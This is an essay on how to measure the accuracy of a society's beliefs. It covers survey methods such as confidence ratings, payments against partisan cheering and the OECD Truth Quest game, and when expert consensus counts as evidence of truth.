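Dunn and Ahlstrom-Vij argue in *Is Reliabilism a Form of Consequentialism?* that the trade-off objection uses "consequentialist" in two senses, and that reliabilism is consequentialist only in the sense that doesn't produce trade-offs. Reliabilism forbids unreliably formed beliefs even when they would have excellent results. Goldman judges institutions by how much true belief they produce, and that standard includes no such prohibition.

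Ahlstrom-Vij and Dunn develop this problem in *Why no true Reliabilist should endorse Reliabilism* (2020), using the example of climate change. They think it highly likely that most people on both sides have adopted the view that suits their political group. This process is unreliable, since different groups reach conflicting conclusions, but it has led one side to the truth. Research on science communication suggests that campaigners could persuade the other side too, by appealing to its values or using spokespeople it trusts. Such a campaign would raise the community's accuracy by giving people beliefs that reliabilists consider unjustified.

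Ahlstrom-Vij and Dunn conclude that anyone who valued justification as a route to truth should choose truth over justification. They recommend "epistemic utilitarianism", on which people should form beliefs in whatever way promotes true belief across the community. They accept that this can require sacrifices. In an example from Julia Driver, a man called Conrad argues so badly for his mostly false beliefs that everyone who talks to him ends up believing the opposite. On their view, Conrad might be obliged to carry on if every realistic alternative would leave the community much less accurate. They leave moral objections to ethics.

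So the reliabilist reply doesn't apply to a society, as its own defenders show. Berker's objection, in its original form, doesn't apply either, because it concerns whether a particular belief is justified. He sets aside theories that assess only complete systems of belief because they give no guidance on what to believe. A measure of collective truth doesn't need to give that guidance. It can record that Conrad's town is well informed without implying that his beliefs are justified.

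The objection returns when officials use the measure to decide what to do. Suppose a donor offers to build a school for a thousand children on condition that it teaches one false doctrine. If each child would also learn a hundred truths there, almost any weighted average would favour accepting. The children who gain are also the ones deceived, whereas in Conrad's town one person is wrong for everyone else's benefit. Berker himself allows that some trade-offs between people, like the one in Conrad's town, may be acceptable. People can reasonably disagree about which ones, but only if the measure shows who became less accurate, and about what, as well as the overall change.

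The climate campaign also has a practical weakness. People who accept the science out of loyalty to their group may abandon it if the group changes its mind, whereas people who understand the evidence have a reason to keep accepting it.

### Privacy, dangerous knowledge and well-being

Residents may be intensely curious about a neighbour's medical records, so weighting truths by how much people want to know them would reward a town for leaking those records. Ahlstrom-Vij and Dunn hold that other considerations, including a right to privacy, can outweigh the reasons for promoting true belief. Leaving private facts out of a survey would stop it from rewarding leaks, but it could still reward other invasions of privacy. If the town read everyone's letters, beliefs about crime might become more accurate, and the score would rise without accounting for the residents' loss of privacy.

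Some truths are dangerous when they spread. In *Information Hazards* (2011), the philosopher Nick Bostrom uses the title term only for risks of harm from true information. His examples include the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen, which could help someone make a weapon, and knowledge that undermines insurance. If everyone knew whose house would burn down, nobody else would buy fire insurance, and the unlucky owners could no longer share the cost.

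A single weight doesn't work for a question about the pathogen's sequence, because it may be good for a few vaccine researchers to know the answer and very bad for a million other people to know it. A negative weight would reward people for being wrong, or for pretending to be, and asking about the sequence in a survey could draw attention to it. The sensible course is to leave the question out and judge separately who needs the answer.

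Kitcher discusses a more contentious kind of harm. He argues that scientists may have a duty not to investigate whether a disadvantaged group is naturally less able, if the evidence is likely to be ambiguous and a prejudiced public would read it as confirmation. He still opposes an official ban, partly because people would suspect the authorities of hiding the truth. Steve Fuller's question about who decides which truths to spread is harder to answer here than for a pathogen, because judging the danger requires predicting how the public will reason.

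False beliefs can also be good for the people who hold them. Allan Hazlett, whose work Ahlstrom-Vij and Dunn discuss, argues that flattering illusions about oneself support self-esteem and help protect against depression. A survey about public affairs would rarely cover such beliefs, so their benefits are less of a problem for the measure than for the general claim that everyone should believe the truth about everything.

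Two beliefs can also score equally well on accuracy when one has much better consequences. In another of Berker's cases, a chess player has a 90% chance of surviving an illness if she believes she will recover and a 10% chance if she doesn't. Suppose believing means a credence of 0.9 in her recovery, and not believing means a credence of 0.1. She would be perfectly calibrated either way, with an expected Brier penalty of 0.09, so the score gives her no reason to prefer the belief that would probably save her life.

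### Moral claims

Many of the questions that divide people most are moral, and philosophers disagree about whether these have true answers. Moral realists think "the death penalty is wrong" is true or false regardless of what anyone believes. Expressivists think someone who says it is mainly expressing disapproval, which makes it unclear what an accurate answer would be. Error theorists think such claims are false because they refer to moral facts that don't exist, so a town where everyone thinks torture is wrong would score zero on that question. Some relativists hold that moral truth depends on a community's own standards. A community could then hardly be wrong about its basic values, and accuracy on those questions would amount to consensus.

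A survey can avoid the dispute over moral realism by asking only about the facts that people cite in moral arguments, such as whether executions deter murder. But if a society came to see slavery as wrong, its score would improve only if people also corrected factual errors made in defense of slavery, such as false beliefs about the abilities of enslaved people. Realists will think that the survey has missed one of the most important things a society can learn. Including moral questions would require an answer key, and people who reject realism would say that the key recorded only the values of whoever wrote it.

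## Finding out what people believe

Most of what researchers know about the accuracy of public beliefs comes from quizzes. In *What Americans Know about Politics and Why It Matters* (1996), the political scientists Michael Delli Carpini and Scott Keeter reviewed decades of factual questions from American polls and recommended five for general use. An interviewer asks about vetoes, House seats, what office a named politician holds, who decides whether a law is constitutional, and which party is more conservative. The score is the number of right answers.

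A short set of questions like this ranks people by knowledge fairly well, because those who know one such fact tend to know the others. Even apart from Lupia's doubts about whether the facts matter, it is a poor measure of accuracy, because someone who has never heard of the veto rule gets the same zero on that question as someone who is sure that a simple majority can override a veto.

### Uninformed or misinformed

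*Misinformation and the Currency of Democratic Citizenship* (Kuklinski, Quirk and colleagues, 2000) distinguishes uninformed people, who have no belief about a matter, from misinformed people, who firmly hold a false one. The difference hardly matters for many quiz questions, since believing that the Supreme Court has thirteen justices has no consequences. It matters more for policy, because uninformed people's guesses should roughly cancel out, while misinformed people may share an error and push public opinion in one direction. Misinformed people should also be harder to correct.

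The researchers telephoned 1,160 residents of Illinois and gave about 300 of them a quiz on six facts about welfare, each with five possible answers. After each question they asked how confident the person was. The share who answered incorrectly ranged from two-thirds, for the proportion of welfare families who were African-American, to 90%, for the proportion of the federal budget spent on welfare. Only 3% got more than half the facts right.

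Someone guessing at random would get each question wrong 80% of the time and would have a 1.7% chance of getting more than half right. So people did slightly better than guessing on the first question and worse on the second. Ignorance alone doesn't easily explain a result worse than chance, although people who have no idea may avoid the ends of a list, and the right answer, 1%, was presumably the lowest option. Respondents who counted Medicaid or food stamps as welfare could also have given a much higher figure without being wrong about how much any program spends.

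The direction of the errors is better evidence of misinformation. On four of the six questions, most people's mistakes made welfare look worse than it was, and someone who erred that way on one question tended to do so on others. Counting near misses as correct made little difference. Even when 5% of the budget was accepted as a correct answer, nearly two-thirds of respondents still grossly overestimated welfare spending. Kuklinski and colleagues told another group the six facts before asking whether welfare should be cut. They concluded that people generally resist such facts and use them only when the presentation is extremely obtrusive.

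Later researchers took up the idea of asking about confidence. Josh Pasek, Gaurav Sood and Jon Krosnick, in *Misinformed About the Affordable Care Act?* (2015), studied beliefs about Barack Obama's health insurance law. Respondents judged whether each provision on a list of real and invented ones was in the law, then said how certain they were. Many people were wrong about many provisions, but far fewer were confident in their wrong answers. A poll that reported every wrong answer as a false belief would have greatly exaggerated how misinformed Americans were about the law. *Misinformed?* (2021), a Duke University dissertation, makes the same criticism of research on political misperceptions generally.

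### Whether confident errors last

A person who firmly believes something should still believe it a few weeks later. In *Measuring Misperceptions?*, Matthew Graham (2023) used this as a test. He ran five surveys on government budgets, political controversies, the economy, science and COVID-19, recorded how certain people were of each answer, and later asked the same people again.

In his model, a stated credence is the person's underlying credence plus an error that depends on what comes to mind at the time. If the errors in the two surveys are unrelated, people's average stated credence in the second survey is a fair estimate of their average underlying credence in the first. The table shows the result for people who had claimed to be 100% certain.

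| First answer | Average credence in that answer when asked again |
|---|---|
| Right | about 0.95 |
| Wrong | about 0.75 |

So people who claimed to be certain of a falsehood generally found it plausible but weren't deeply convinced. The difference has a large effect on scores, because the Brier penalty for believing a falsehood is 0.56 at a credence of 0.75 and 1 at certainty.

Graham calls these answers "miseducated" guesses. For example, someone may call a true story about Donald Trump false because she thinks the media always make things up about him. She has no belief about this particular story, but she would probably guess the same way again. He found similar stability in answers that nobody has a political reason to give, such as that electrons are larger than atoms or that lasers work by focusing sound waves. Denial that global temperatures have risen was less stable still, and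 even people who said they were certain of it seemed mostly to be guessing blindly.

An average of 0.75 could still include some firm believers, since the average would be the same if half the group stayed at 1 and the other half guessed at random. Some people may also have looked up the answer between surveys, which would lower the figure for wrong answers but not for right ones. Even if either happened, the usual practice of treating every confident wrong answer as a settled belief would still be mistaken.

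Response options can produce confident errors too. In an earlier study, Graham found that about one in ten respondents was "very" or "absolutely" certain of a wrong answer to questions about officeholders and institutional rules. Some options were traps that could make people feel sure by putting a familiar name in the wrong job, such as Nancy Pelosi as leader of the Senate minority.

Graham found that practice with the confidence scale increased the stability of measured misperceptions by about 40%. Respondents read four short descriptions of someone answering a question about the price of petrol, guessed how certain that person was, and then learned which level of certainty fitted best. This took 60 to 90 seconds, so it's a quick way to improve any survey that asks for credences.

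### Truth Quest

Quizzes about welfare or the Senate are hard to reuse in other countries. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich democracies, tried to avoid this problem with a survey designed as a game. *The OECD Truth Quest Survey* (Lesher, Pawelec and Fogarassy, 2024) reports results from 40,765 people in 21 countries, about 2,000 in most of them. Players chose an avatar, saw 28 claims laid out like social media posts, and marked each one true or false.

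The claims covered health, the environment and international affairs. The designers began with more than 25,000 claims that fact-checkers had already judged. They removed claims about participating countries and claims on topics that were widely known or likely to be controversial, such as COVID-19 and the war in Ukraine. They also added twelve claims written by GPT-4, an AI model. The exclusions made the test fairer across countries, but they also mean that Truth Quest mostly measures how well people judge claims they haven't met before. A country could do well even if its residents had badly mistaken beliefs about vaccines or their own economy.

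The formula is simple:

score = correct responses / claims seen

The average score was 60%, ranging from 54% in Brazil to 66% in Finland. People were right about 56% of the true claims and 61% of the false ones. Lesher and colleagues compare the average with the 50% expected from tossing a coin.

Coin-tossing is the wrong comparison, because 36 of the 54 claims behind the published results were false. The OECD's report doesn't give the number of true claims among each person's 28, but if the mix was the same, someone who rejected every claim would score 67%, more than the average player and even the average Finn.

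| | True claims right | False claims right | Score if a third are true | Score if half are true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rejects everything | 0% | 100% | 67% | 50% |
| Accepts everything | 100% | 0% | 33% | 50% |
| Tosses a coin | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Average player | 56% | 61% | 59% | 59% |

The published averages suggest that true claims may have been even scarcer. Scores of 56% on true claims and 61% on false ones combine to exactly 60% if a fifth of the claims are true. With that mix, a player who rejected every claim would score 80%. Because the averages are rounded, the true share could have been different, but not much more than two-fifths. So a player who rejected every claim would probably have done at least as well as the average player.

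The mix of true and false claims also affects comparisons between groups. Suppose two groups are equally good at telling true claims from false ones, but the second is ten percentage points more likely to accept any claim. The first group gets 56% of the true claims and 61% of the false ones right, while the second gets 66% and 51% right. If a third of the claims are true, the first group scores 59% overall and the second scores 56%.

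Several of the OECD's findings could partly reflect a general tendency to accept or reject claims. People who trust news on social media a lot scored 54%, against 62% for those who trust it little or not at all, and trusting people presumably accept more claims. People over 65 did ten points better than the youngest adults at recognising satire as false, but five points worse at recognising true claims. Finland's lead comes entirely from rejecting false claims. Finns were right about 56% of the true ones, the same as the average for all 21 countries, while Americans were right about 63%, the highest of any country in the study.

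Before the game, players rated their overall ability to recognise false and misleading content. Confident players scored 61% and the others 60%, a difference that wasn't statistically significant. Men were more confident than women in every country, and young people were generally more confident than old ones. Lesher and colleagues conclude that surveys of self-rated ability are a poor substitute for testing people. This seems right, but confidence in individual answers, which Truth Quest didn't measure, may still be informative. A player who can't judge her overall ability may know which of her 28 answers were guesses.

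### Discernment and scepticism

Researchers can measure discernment and scepticism bias separately. Discernment, the ability to tell true from false, is the share of true claims people accept minus the share of false claims they accept. Scepticism bias, which reflects how willing people are to accept claims, is the error rate on true claims minus the error rate on false ones. It is positive if people doubt true claims more often than they believe false ones. Truth Quest players accepted 56% of true claims and 39% of false ones, so their discernment was 17 points. They were wrong about 44% of the true claims and 39% of the false ones, so their scepticism bias was 5 points.

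The broadest evidence on both comes from Pfänder and Altay, in *Spotting false news and doubting true news*. They combined 67 papers in which people rated the accuracy of real news items, with 194,438 participants in 40 countries. To compare results across different rating scales, they divided each difference by the standard deviation of the ratings, which gives a statistic called Cohen's *d*.

| | Average effect (*d*) | 95% confidence interval |
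|---|---|---|
| Discernment | 1.12 | 1.01 to 1.22 |
| Scepticism bias | 0.32 | 0.24 to 0.39 |

The first effect is large. If ratings followed a bell curve, a randomly chosen rating of a true item would be higher than a randomly chosen rating of a false one nearly four times in five. Discernment was positive in 298 of 303 estimates, and in about 80% of the individuals for whom Pfänder and Altay had raw data. The second effect is small, and only 59% of individuals leaned towards scepticism. Even so, it is evidence against the common view that the public is gullible and mainly needs to learn to doubt.

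People told true news from false about equally well whether or not it suited their party, but they were far more sceptical of news that didn't, by 0.78 standard deviations. They showed no clear bias towards believing or doubting news that did.

These averages depend a lot on how belief is measured. Studies with a four-point scale found an average scepticism bias of 0.51, while those with a seven-point scale found almost none. People were also more sceptical of headlines shown with a picture and an introductory sentence than of plain text. In Truth Quest, falsely attributing a true claim to AI made little difference on average to whether people accepted it. But people who expected AI to improve their lives accepted the labelled claim 59% of the time, against 52% for those who didn't. The two groups scored almost the same on the whole game.

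The choice of news items matters even more. Most studies took their false items from fact-checking websites. Three papers instead collected fresh headlines from news outlets and had them checked soon afterwards. They found lower discernment, and their participants were too credulous rather than too sceptical. Truth Quest's discernment is also low, at about 0.35 when converted to the same units, compared with an average of about 0.91 for studies that also allowed only two answers. The OECD's exclusion of familiar topics may explain much of the gap, since people who already know about a subject don't have to judge a claim by how it sounds.

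How well people tell true news from false on a test depends on which true and false items researchers show them, so a single test can't establish how well the public does this in general. Belief in true news and belief in false news are still worth reporting separately, especially because some training against misinformation lowers both.

### Cheering for one's party

Even a well-chosen question won't reveal what people believe if they answer it insincerely. Democrats and Republicans often give different answers to questions of fact, such as whether unemployment rose under a particular president. They may believe different things, or they may be answering to show support for their party, which researchers call expressive responding.

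John Bullock and colleagues tested this in *Partisan Bias in Factual Beliefs about Politics* (2015). In two experiments, small payments for correct answers reduced the gap between Democrats' and Republicans' answers by more than half. When they also paid a smaller amount for "don't know", the gap shrank by about 80%. If 70% of Democrats and 40% of Republicans would normally say that unemployment had fallen, a 60% reduction would narrow the 30-point gap to 12 points, and an 80% reduction would narrow it to 6.

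Paying people to say "don't know" reveals guessing. If a right answer earns £1 and "don't know" earns 60p, a person should expect to earn more by answering only if she is more than 60% confident. Many partisans chose "don't know", so they had apparently been giving answers that favoured their party on questions they knew little about. Someone who is only about 50% sure of either answer is being almost honest when she picks the one that flatters her party.

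Markus Prior, Gaurav Sood and Kabir Khanna got a similar result in *You Cannot Be Serious* (2015), when they asked nationally representative samples about the economy. Payments reduced the party gap, and so did an on-screen appeal to answer accurately. They concluded that ordinary surveys record a mixture of what partisans know and what they would like to be true.

A smaller gap means that the two parties disagreed less than their unpaid answers suggested. It doesn't necessarily mean more accurate answers, since the parties could converge on a mistake.

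Cheering for one's party explains less of why people endorse political rumours. In *Telling the Truth about Believing the Lies?* (2018), Adam Berinsky ran several experiments designed to discourage such cheering. He asked Republicans whether Obama was a Muslim, and Democrats whether people in the federal government had known in advance about the attacks of 11 September. Hardly anyone gave up the rumour, so he concluded that most people who endorse such claims are sincere.

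Graham thinks polls on most issues exaggerate how much misinformation Americans believe, because some respondents are cheering for their side and others are guessing. His paper *Trump's Big Lie* finds a clear exception. Techniques for detecting cheering and guessing suggest that most Republicans who say the 2020 election was stolen really believe it. This makes his research on unstable answers more convincing, because it shows that the methods can evidently detect firm false beliefs.

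The evidence conflicts less than it first appears to, because people hold some beliefs more firmly than others. They rarely have firm beliefs about last year's unemployment rate, so a payment of a few pence can change what they report. They may have thought and talked for years about the claim that an election was stolen, so payment may change those answers less. Survey designers therefore can't assume the same rate of insincere answers for every question.

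Paying people for correct answers rewards them for matching the researchers' answer key, which they may not trust. Suppose a respondent is 90% confident that the election was stolen but thinks there is an 80% chance that the researchers will mark that answer wrong. If an answer marked correct earns £1, she expects 80p for saying the election wasn't stolen and 20p for saying it was. If she chooses the answer that she expects to pay more, the researchers will record her as accurate even though her belief hasn't changed. Payment may also encourage people to look up the answer.

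The problem is smaller when respondents have no reason to dispute the answer key. In *Experimental Measurement of Misperception in Political Beliefs*, Carlson and Hill asked people how a randomly chosen participant in another survey had voted in the 2016 presidential election. People answered with probabilities, were paid a small amount for accuracy on each response, and learned more about the voter in stages. The voter's own report determined the correct answer, so the researchers' politics had little effect on it. The method is harder to use for the causes of climate change, because some respondents reject the experts who supply the answer.

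### What a time series would need

A single survey can't show whether a society's beliefs are becoming more accurate. The OECD lists the Truth Quest score among its indicators of digital progress, but in 2026 its web page on misinformation, the OECD hub, still showed the 2024 results. The OECD does repeat its survey of trust in public institutions, which began with 22 countries in 2021 and covers 38 in the latest OECD report. But that survey records how people perceive their governments, and the Truth Quest results give a reason not to treat perceptions as a substitute for accuracy.

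Longer series exist for narrow subjects. American surveys have repeated a short science quiz for decades, with the same questions about electrons and lasers that Graham used. The National Science Board's *Science and Engineering Indicators* reports little change in the average score. Such a quiz is good for tracking how well people know schoolbook science, but it can't show whether they have become better informed about anything new.

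A broader series would have to deal with two kinds of sampling error, one of which comes from the choice of people. With 2,000 respondents, the margin of error is about 2 percentage points on one question and about 3 on the change between two separate surveys. Detecting a change of one point would take roughly 18,000 people in each survey. Interviewing the same people again, or averaging over many questions, would reduce that number.

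The other kind comes from the choice of questions, and adding respondents doesn't reduce it. Suppose the share of people who get a claim right varies between claims with a standard deviation of 15 points. Average scores on two fresh sets of 54 claims would then typically differ by about 3 points even if nobody's beliefs had changed. Repeating every question would avoid this, but the quiz would gradually go out of date and people might learn the answers. The practical compromise is to keep perhaps half the questions from each round and choose the new ones by a fixed rule. Researchers can then use the repeated questions to tell whether a new set is easier or harder.

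Each topic should have a true and a false version, and respondents should see one of the two, chosen at random for each topic. Half the sample might judge "welfare takes more than 5% of the federal budget" and the other half "welfare takes less than 5% of the federal budget". Someone who agrees with every statement, or rejects every statement, would then score about 50%.

After a minute of practice with the scale, respondents should say how likely they think each claim is to be true, so that a proper scoring rule can distinguish ignorance from error. Researchers should re-interview some of them within weeks to see which errors last, and pay a randomly chosen group for accuracy. If the gap between parties widened as much among paid respondents as among unpaid ones, their beliefs would probably have moved apart, but if it widened only among the unpaid, people would probably be giving more answers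 that support their party instead of saying what they believe.

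## When agreement is evidence of truth

Survey designers usually mark answers against what experts or fact-checkers agree on, instead of checking the facts themselves. This is reasonable only if that agreement is good evidence of truth. Agreement is evidence to the extent that it would have been less likely if the claim were false. Astronomers who separately calculate the date of the next eclipse would probably not all arrive at the same wrong date, so their agreement is strong evidence. Agreement among a guru's followers is not evidence, because they would agree with him whatever he said.

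### Condorcet's jury theorem

In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, worked out how likely a majority is to be right about a yes-or-no question. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) sets out his two assumptions in modern form. First, every voter has the same chance of being right, and that chance is above one half. Second, the voters are independent, so learning that one is right doesn't change the chance that another is. Under these assumptions, a larger group (with an odd number of voters, to avoid ties) is more likely to have a correct majority, and this likelihood approaches 100% as the group grows.

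If each of 101 voters has a 60% chance of being right, the chance that at least 51 of them are right is

sum, for k from 51 to 101, of C(101, k) × 0.6ᵏ × 0.4¹⁰¹⁻ᵏ ≈ 0.98

where C(101, k) is the number of ways to choose k voters from 101.

| Voters | Majority right if each is right 60% of the time | Majority right if each is right 40% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 40% |
| 3 | 65% | 35% |
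| 11 | 75% | 25% |
| 101 | 98% | 2% |

On average, about 61 of the 101 voters in the middle column are right, and chance seldom brings that number down to 50. By the same arithmetic, a large group in the last column is almost certain to be wrong. So a big majority is good evidence only if we already have reason to think its members do better than chance on this kind of question.

### Shared mistakes

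Independence is harder to achieve than it looks. A secret ballot stops voters from copying each other, but they may still have read the same newspaper or believed the same lying witness. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that such common causes usually make people right or wrong together.

For estimates of a quantity, a short formula gives the cost. If each person's error has variance σ² and any two people's errors have a correlation of ρ, then

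variance of the average error = σ² × (1 + (n − 1)ρ) / n

If people's errors are independent, their correlation ρ is zero and the variance of the average estimate is σ²/n, where σ² is the variance of one person's error. If the errors are correlated, the average of n people is only as accurate as the average of n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent people. When ρ is 0.2, 101 people are equivalent to 101/21, or about five, independent people. Adding more people hardly helps, because even a million would be equivalent to no more than five.

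Votes behave similarly. Suppose 101 jurors all see the same evidence. In three-quarters of trials the evidence is sound, and each juror has a 70% chance of reaching the right verdict. In the other quarter it is misleading, and each has only a 30% chance. Each juror is right 60% of the time overall. If their errors were independent, the majority would be right in about 98% of trials. Here it is right in only about 75%, because it is nearly always wrong when the evidence is misleading, and adding more jurors would not change that.

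This changes what an observer should conclude from a vote. Suppose she considers two answers equally likely, then sees 61 votes for one and 40 for the other. If the voters are independent and each is right 60% of the time, each of the 21 votes in the margin multiplies the odds that the majority is right by 0.6/0.4, bringing them to about 5,000 to 1. If the voters are like the jurors, the odds are 3 to 1, and even a unanimous vote would not raise them.

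We could restore independence by considering only trials with the same evidence, since one juror's mistake would then not change the probability of another's. But when that evidence is misleading, the jurors are no longer right more often than not. The encyclopedia calls this a fundamental tension between Condorcet's two assumptions, because the steps that make one plausible usually make the other false.

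### What happens when people see each other's answers

Experts also talk to each other, and estimation experiments show how this can produce agreement with or without improving accuracy. Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues (2011), in *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect*, asked 144 students in Zurich six questions about geography and crime, such as how many murders Switzerland registered in 2006. Students in groups of twelve answered each question five times and earned money for estimates close to the truth. Between rounds they saw the group's average on some questions, everyone's estimates on others, and nothing on the rest.

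When students saw other people's answers, their estimates became more similar, but the error of the group's average changed only slightly. The truth also ended up nearer the edge of the range of estimates, which made the range less useful to anyone consulting the group. The students still grew more confident.

They had still learned from each other, because by the diversity prediction theorem their individual estimates must have become more accurate on average. (Lorenz and colleagues measured variance and error on a logarithmic scale because the guesses varied so widely.) A score-then-combine measure would therefore have shown improvement, even though the group's merged answer was hardly any better.

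In *Network dynamics of social influence in the wisdom of crowds*, Becker, Brackbill and Centola (2017) found that the merged answer can improve as well. They randomly assigned people to a decentralised network in which everyone had the same number of contacts, a centralised network in which everyone was connected to one central person, or a control group. Average estimates became more accurate in the decentralised networks and tended to become less accurate in the centralised ones.

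The proposed explanation is that people who started closer to the truth tended to revise their estimates less. Suppose the right answer is 100, and four people guess 90, 60, 50 and 40, for an average of 60. Each person sees the average and either moves halfway towards it or holds firm.

| Who holds firm | Revised guesses | New average |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 75, 60, 55, 50 | 60 |
| The person who guessed 90 | 90, 60, 55, 50 | 63.75 |
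| The person who guessed 40 | 75, 60, 55, 40 | 57.5 |

The guesses converge in all three cases, but the average stays the same, improves or gets worse. In a centralised network, everyone moves towards the person in the middle, so the result depends heavily on whether that person is well informed.

The shape of the network can't fully explain why the two experiments differ, because everyone in Lorenz's groups saw the same information and nobody had a central position. The spread of the first guesses matters too. For the Swiss murders, the students' average first guess was 838, although the true figure was 198 and half of them guessed 170 or less. A few enormous guesses pulled the average up. When guesses are spread like this, one person chosen at random is often closer to the truth than the average, so concentrating influence on a few people can help.

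In *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence*, Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues (2022) tested this idea on data from four earlier experiments with 2,885 participants. Centralised influence did better than decentralised influence when the first guesses had a long tail of very high values, and worse otherwise. The researchers assumed that conversation always makes influence more unequal but did not measure this directly, so their explanation may be incomplete. But *Effects of Social Influence on the Wisdom of Crowds* (2012) had reached a similar conclusion from a mathematical model, in which a group's initial diversity and accuracy determine whether influence helps.

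Growing agreement and confidence within a group are therefore poor signs that it has found the truth. An organisation that consults experts should record each expert's opinion before they meet and their joint opinion afterwards. Their agreement is stronger evidence if they already agreed before the meeting, and for different reasons.

### When knowledge is the best explanation

Most people have to judge a scientific consensus without being able to check the claim itself. Boaz Miller, in *When is consensus knowledge based?*, argues that they can infer from the consensus that the claim is true when shared knowledge best explains why the experts agree. Experts may also agree because of luck, misleading evidence, shared prejudice or motives unrelated to truth. In 1956, for example, leading geneticists signed an American report on atomic radiation that concealed their major disagreements about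 safe doses. They feared that physicists would otherwise claim authority over the subject, and they doubted that the public could cope with uncertainty.

Goldman proposed that a second expert's agreement adds weight only if she reached her view at least partly independently of the first. Miller thinks this condition misses some of the value of working together. Researchers who divide up a problem and criticise each other's results rely on each other heavily, and this often improves their conclusions.

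Aviezer Tucker argued that knowledge best explains a group's consensus if the group is large, nobody coerced its members, and they share no interest or bias that could account for their agreement. Soviet biologists' support for Trofim Lysenko's theory of heredity fails this test, because those who rejected the theory risked being sent to the Gulag.

Miriam Solomon's work on the history of science suggests that Tucker's test is too easy to pass, because different biases can lead different people to the same answer. Miller finds this pattern in the agreement on the acid theory of ulcers, which no single bias explained. Doctors deferred to a prominent scientist who had apparently refuted the bacterial theory, physiologists thought the stomach was too acidic for bacteria, and drug companies sold antacids that patients had to keep taking.

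Tucker replies that so many biases would be very unlikely to produce complete agreement. Miller answers that a consensus doesn't need to be complete. If each of 100 people independently has a 95% chance of accepting a claim, all 100 will accept it only about 0.6% of the time, but at least 90 will do so about 99% of the time.

Miller therefore proposes three conditions. The first, social calibration, requires experts to mean the same thing by their main terms and accept the same standards of evidence. Delegates to the 1994 United Nations population conference in Cairo agreed on a document about "reproductive rights" and "family planning", but apparently only because each side could interpret these terms in its own way.

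The second is apparent consilience, which requires that several kinds of evidence point to the same conclusion and that the experts have not ignored or suppressed contrary evidence. Miller asks only that the evidence *seem* to agree, because experts have no single accepted method for combining, say, animal studies with clinical trials.

The third is social diversity. Miller imagines a consensus that passive smoking is harmless, supported by both population studies and chemistry. If tobacco companies turned out to have helped pay for all the research, the agreement would no longer be convincing, however varied the evidence looked. Social diversity also guards against biases that nobody has thought of, much as random assignment does in a drug trial.

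A consensus can meet these conditions to varying degrees. If it fails them, the claim may still be true and the experts may still have good evidence for it, but their agreement gives outsiders no further reason to believe it.

### Oreskes's case for trusting scientists

The historian Naomi Oreskes makes a broader case for relying on scientific consensus in *Why Trust Science?* (2019). She argues that scientists deserve trust because they expose each other's claims to organised criticism, not because any single method makes science reliable. This criticism works best when the critics have different backgrounds and assumptions. A consensus that has survived it can still be wrong, but it is the best guide outsiders have.

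In a 2004 essay in *Science*, Oreskes reported that none of 928 abstracts of scientific papers on climate change disputed that human activity was causing recent warming, though about a quarter took no position. This was good evidence that scientists agreed, but it couldn't show why. The case for believing them therefore also depends on the variety of their evidence and the criticism it had survived.

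She also considers cases in which scientists went badly wrong, such as eugenics. She says eugenics damages her argument less than it seems to, because prominent scientists objected at the time and there was never a real consensus. This is a fair historical point, but it would be a weak defence of consensus in general, because historians can nearly always find someone who objected to a mistaken theory, including the acid theory of ulcers. A test of consensus is useful only if people can apply it before they know who was right.

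### One consensus that held and two positions that didn't

The consensus that HIV causes AIDS has held up well and meets Miller's conditions, though he uses it only to show that a consensus can survive some dissent. The evidence came from blood transfusions, infected mothers and their babies, laboratory research and drug trials, and it convinced researchers in many countries with different sources of funding. The biologist Peter Duesberg instead blamed other causes, including drugs and the blood products that people with haemophilia take. Sarah Darby and colleagues tested his claim in 1995 using records of haemophilia patients across the United Kingdom. Among patients with severe haemophilia, the yearly death rate stayed at about 8 per thousand in those without HIV but reached 81 per thousand in those with it.

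In South Africa, President Thabo Mbeki took the dissenters from this consensus seriously, and his government delayed providing antiretroviral drugs. Pride Chigwedere and colleagues (2008) estimated that the delay led to more than 330,000 deaths.

The acid theory of ulcers would have been harder to judge. In 1954 an American doctor, Eddy Palmer, reported finding no bacteria in stomach samples from more than a thousand patients, and the consensus lasted about thirty more years. An outsider in 1975 would have found experts who understood each other and several kinds of evidence that seemed to support the theory. But other researchers had found bacteria in more than a third of stomach samples in 1940, and drug companies had a financial interest in the theory. Miller's conditions could have raised doubts, but only for someone who knew enough to look for the 1940 study.

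Barry Marshall infected himself with the bacteria in 1984 and cured himself with antibiotics. An expert panel at the American National Institutes of Health recommended antibiotics for ulcer patients with the infection in 1994, and Marshall and his colleague Robin Warren won the Nobel Prize in 2005. Most specialists had dismissed both Marshall and Duesberg, so an outsider couldn't tell them apart by how their colleagues treated them, but only Marshall's theory kept passing tests.

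Early official advice on how COVID-19 spreads was wrong. On 28 March 2020 the World Health Organization (WHO) posted on Twitter: "FACT: #COVID19 is NOT airborne." That month 53 of the 61 people at a choir rehearsal in Washington State had fallen ill, which is hard to explain if the virus travels only in large droplets that fall within a metre or two. In July, 239 scientists backed an appeal by Lidia Morawska and Donald Milton for health authorities to recognise airborne spread. The WHO soon acknowledged that airborne spread was possible, but didn't clearly describe it in its public advice until the spring of 2021.

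This position failed all of Miller's conditions. Specialists in hospital infection often reserved "airborne" for diseases such as measles that spread over long distances, while physicists used it for any infectious particles that float in the air. Outbreaks like the choir's conflicted with the official view. Critics complained that the WHO's advisers on infection control included too few experts on how particles move through air. The July appeal showed that scientists had not reached a consensus, and the WHO had announced the view of one group of specialists as fact.

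### What a score against expert opinion measures

A survey marked against expert consensus directly measures how much people agree with experts. It measures accuracy only to the extent that the experts are right. Suppose the experts are right about 97 of a survey's 100 claims. Someone who is right about all 100 scores 97, while someone who repeats the experts' answers scores 100.

A gap of three points is small. On settled questions, expert opinion is usually the best answer key available. Most people who reject a well-supported consensus are wrong, as Duesberg was, so marking them down is usually correct. But errors in the key are most likely on new questions, where some people may already have found the right answer.

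Errors in the key can also make progress look like decline. The example below uses invented figures, but its experts change their minds in 1994, as the panel on ulcers did.

| Year | Public who blame bacteria | Score against expert opinion at the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1984 | 5% | 95% |
| 1993 | 30% | 70% |
| 1995 | 35% | 35% |
| 2005 | 70% | 70% |

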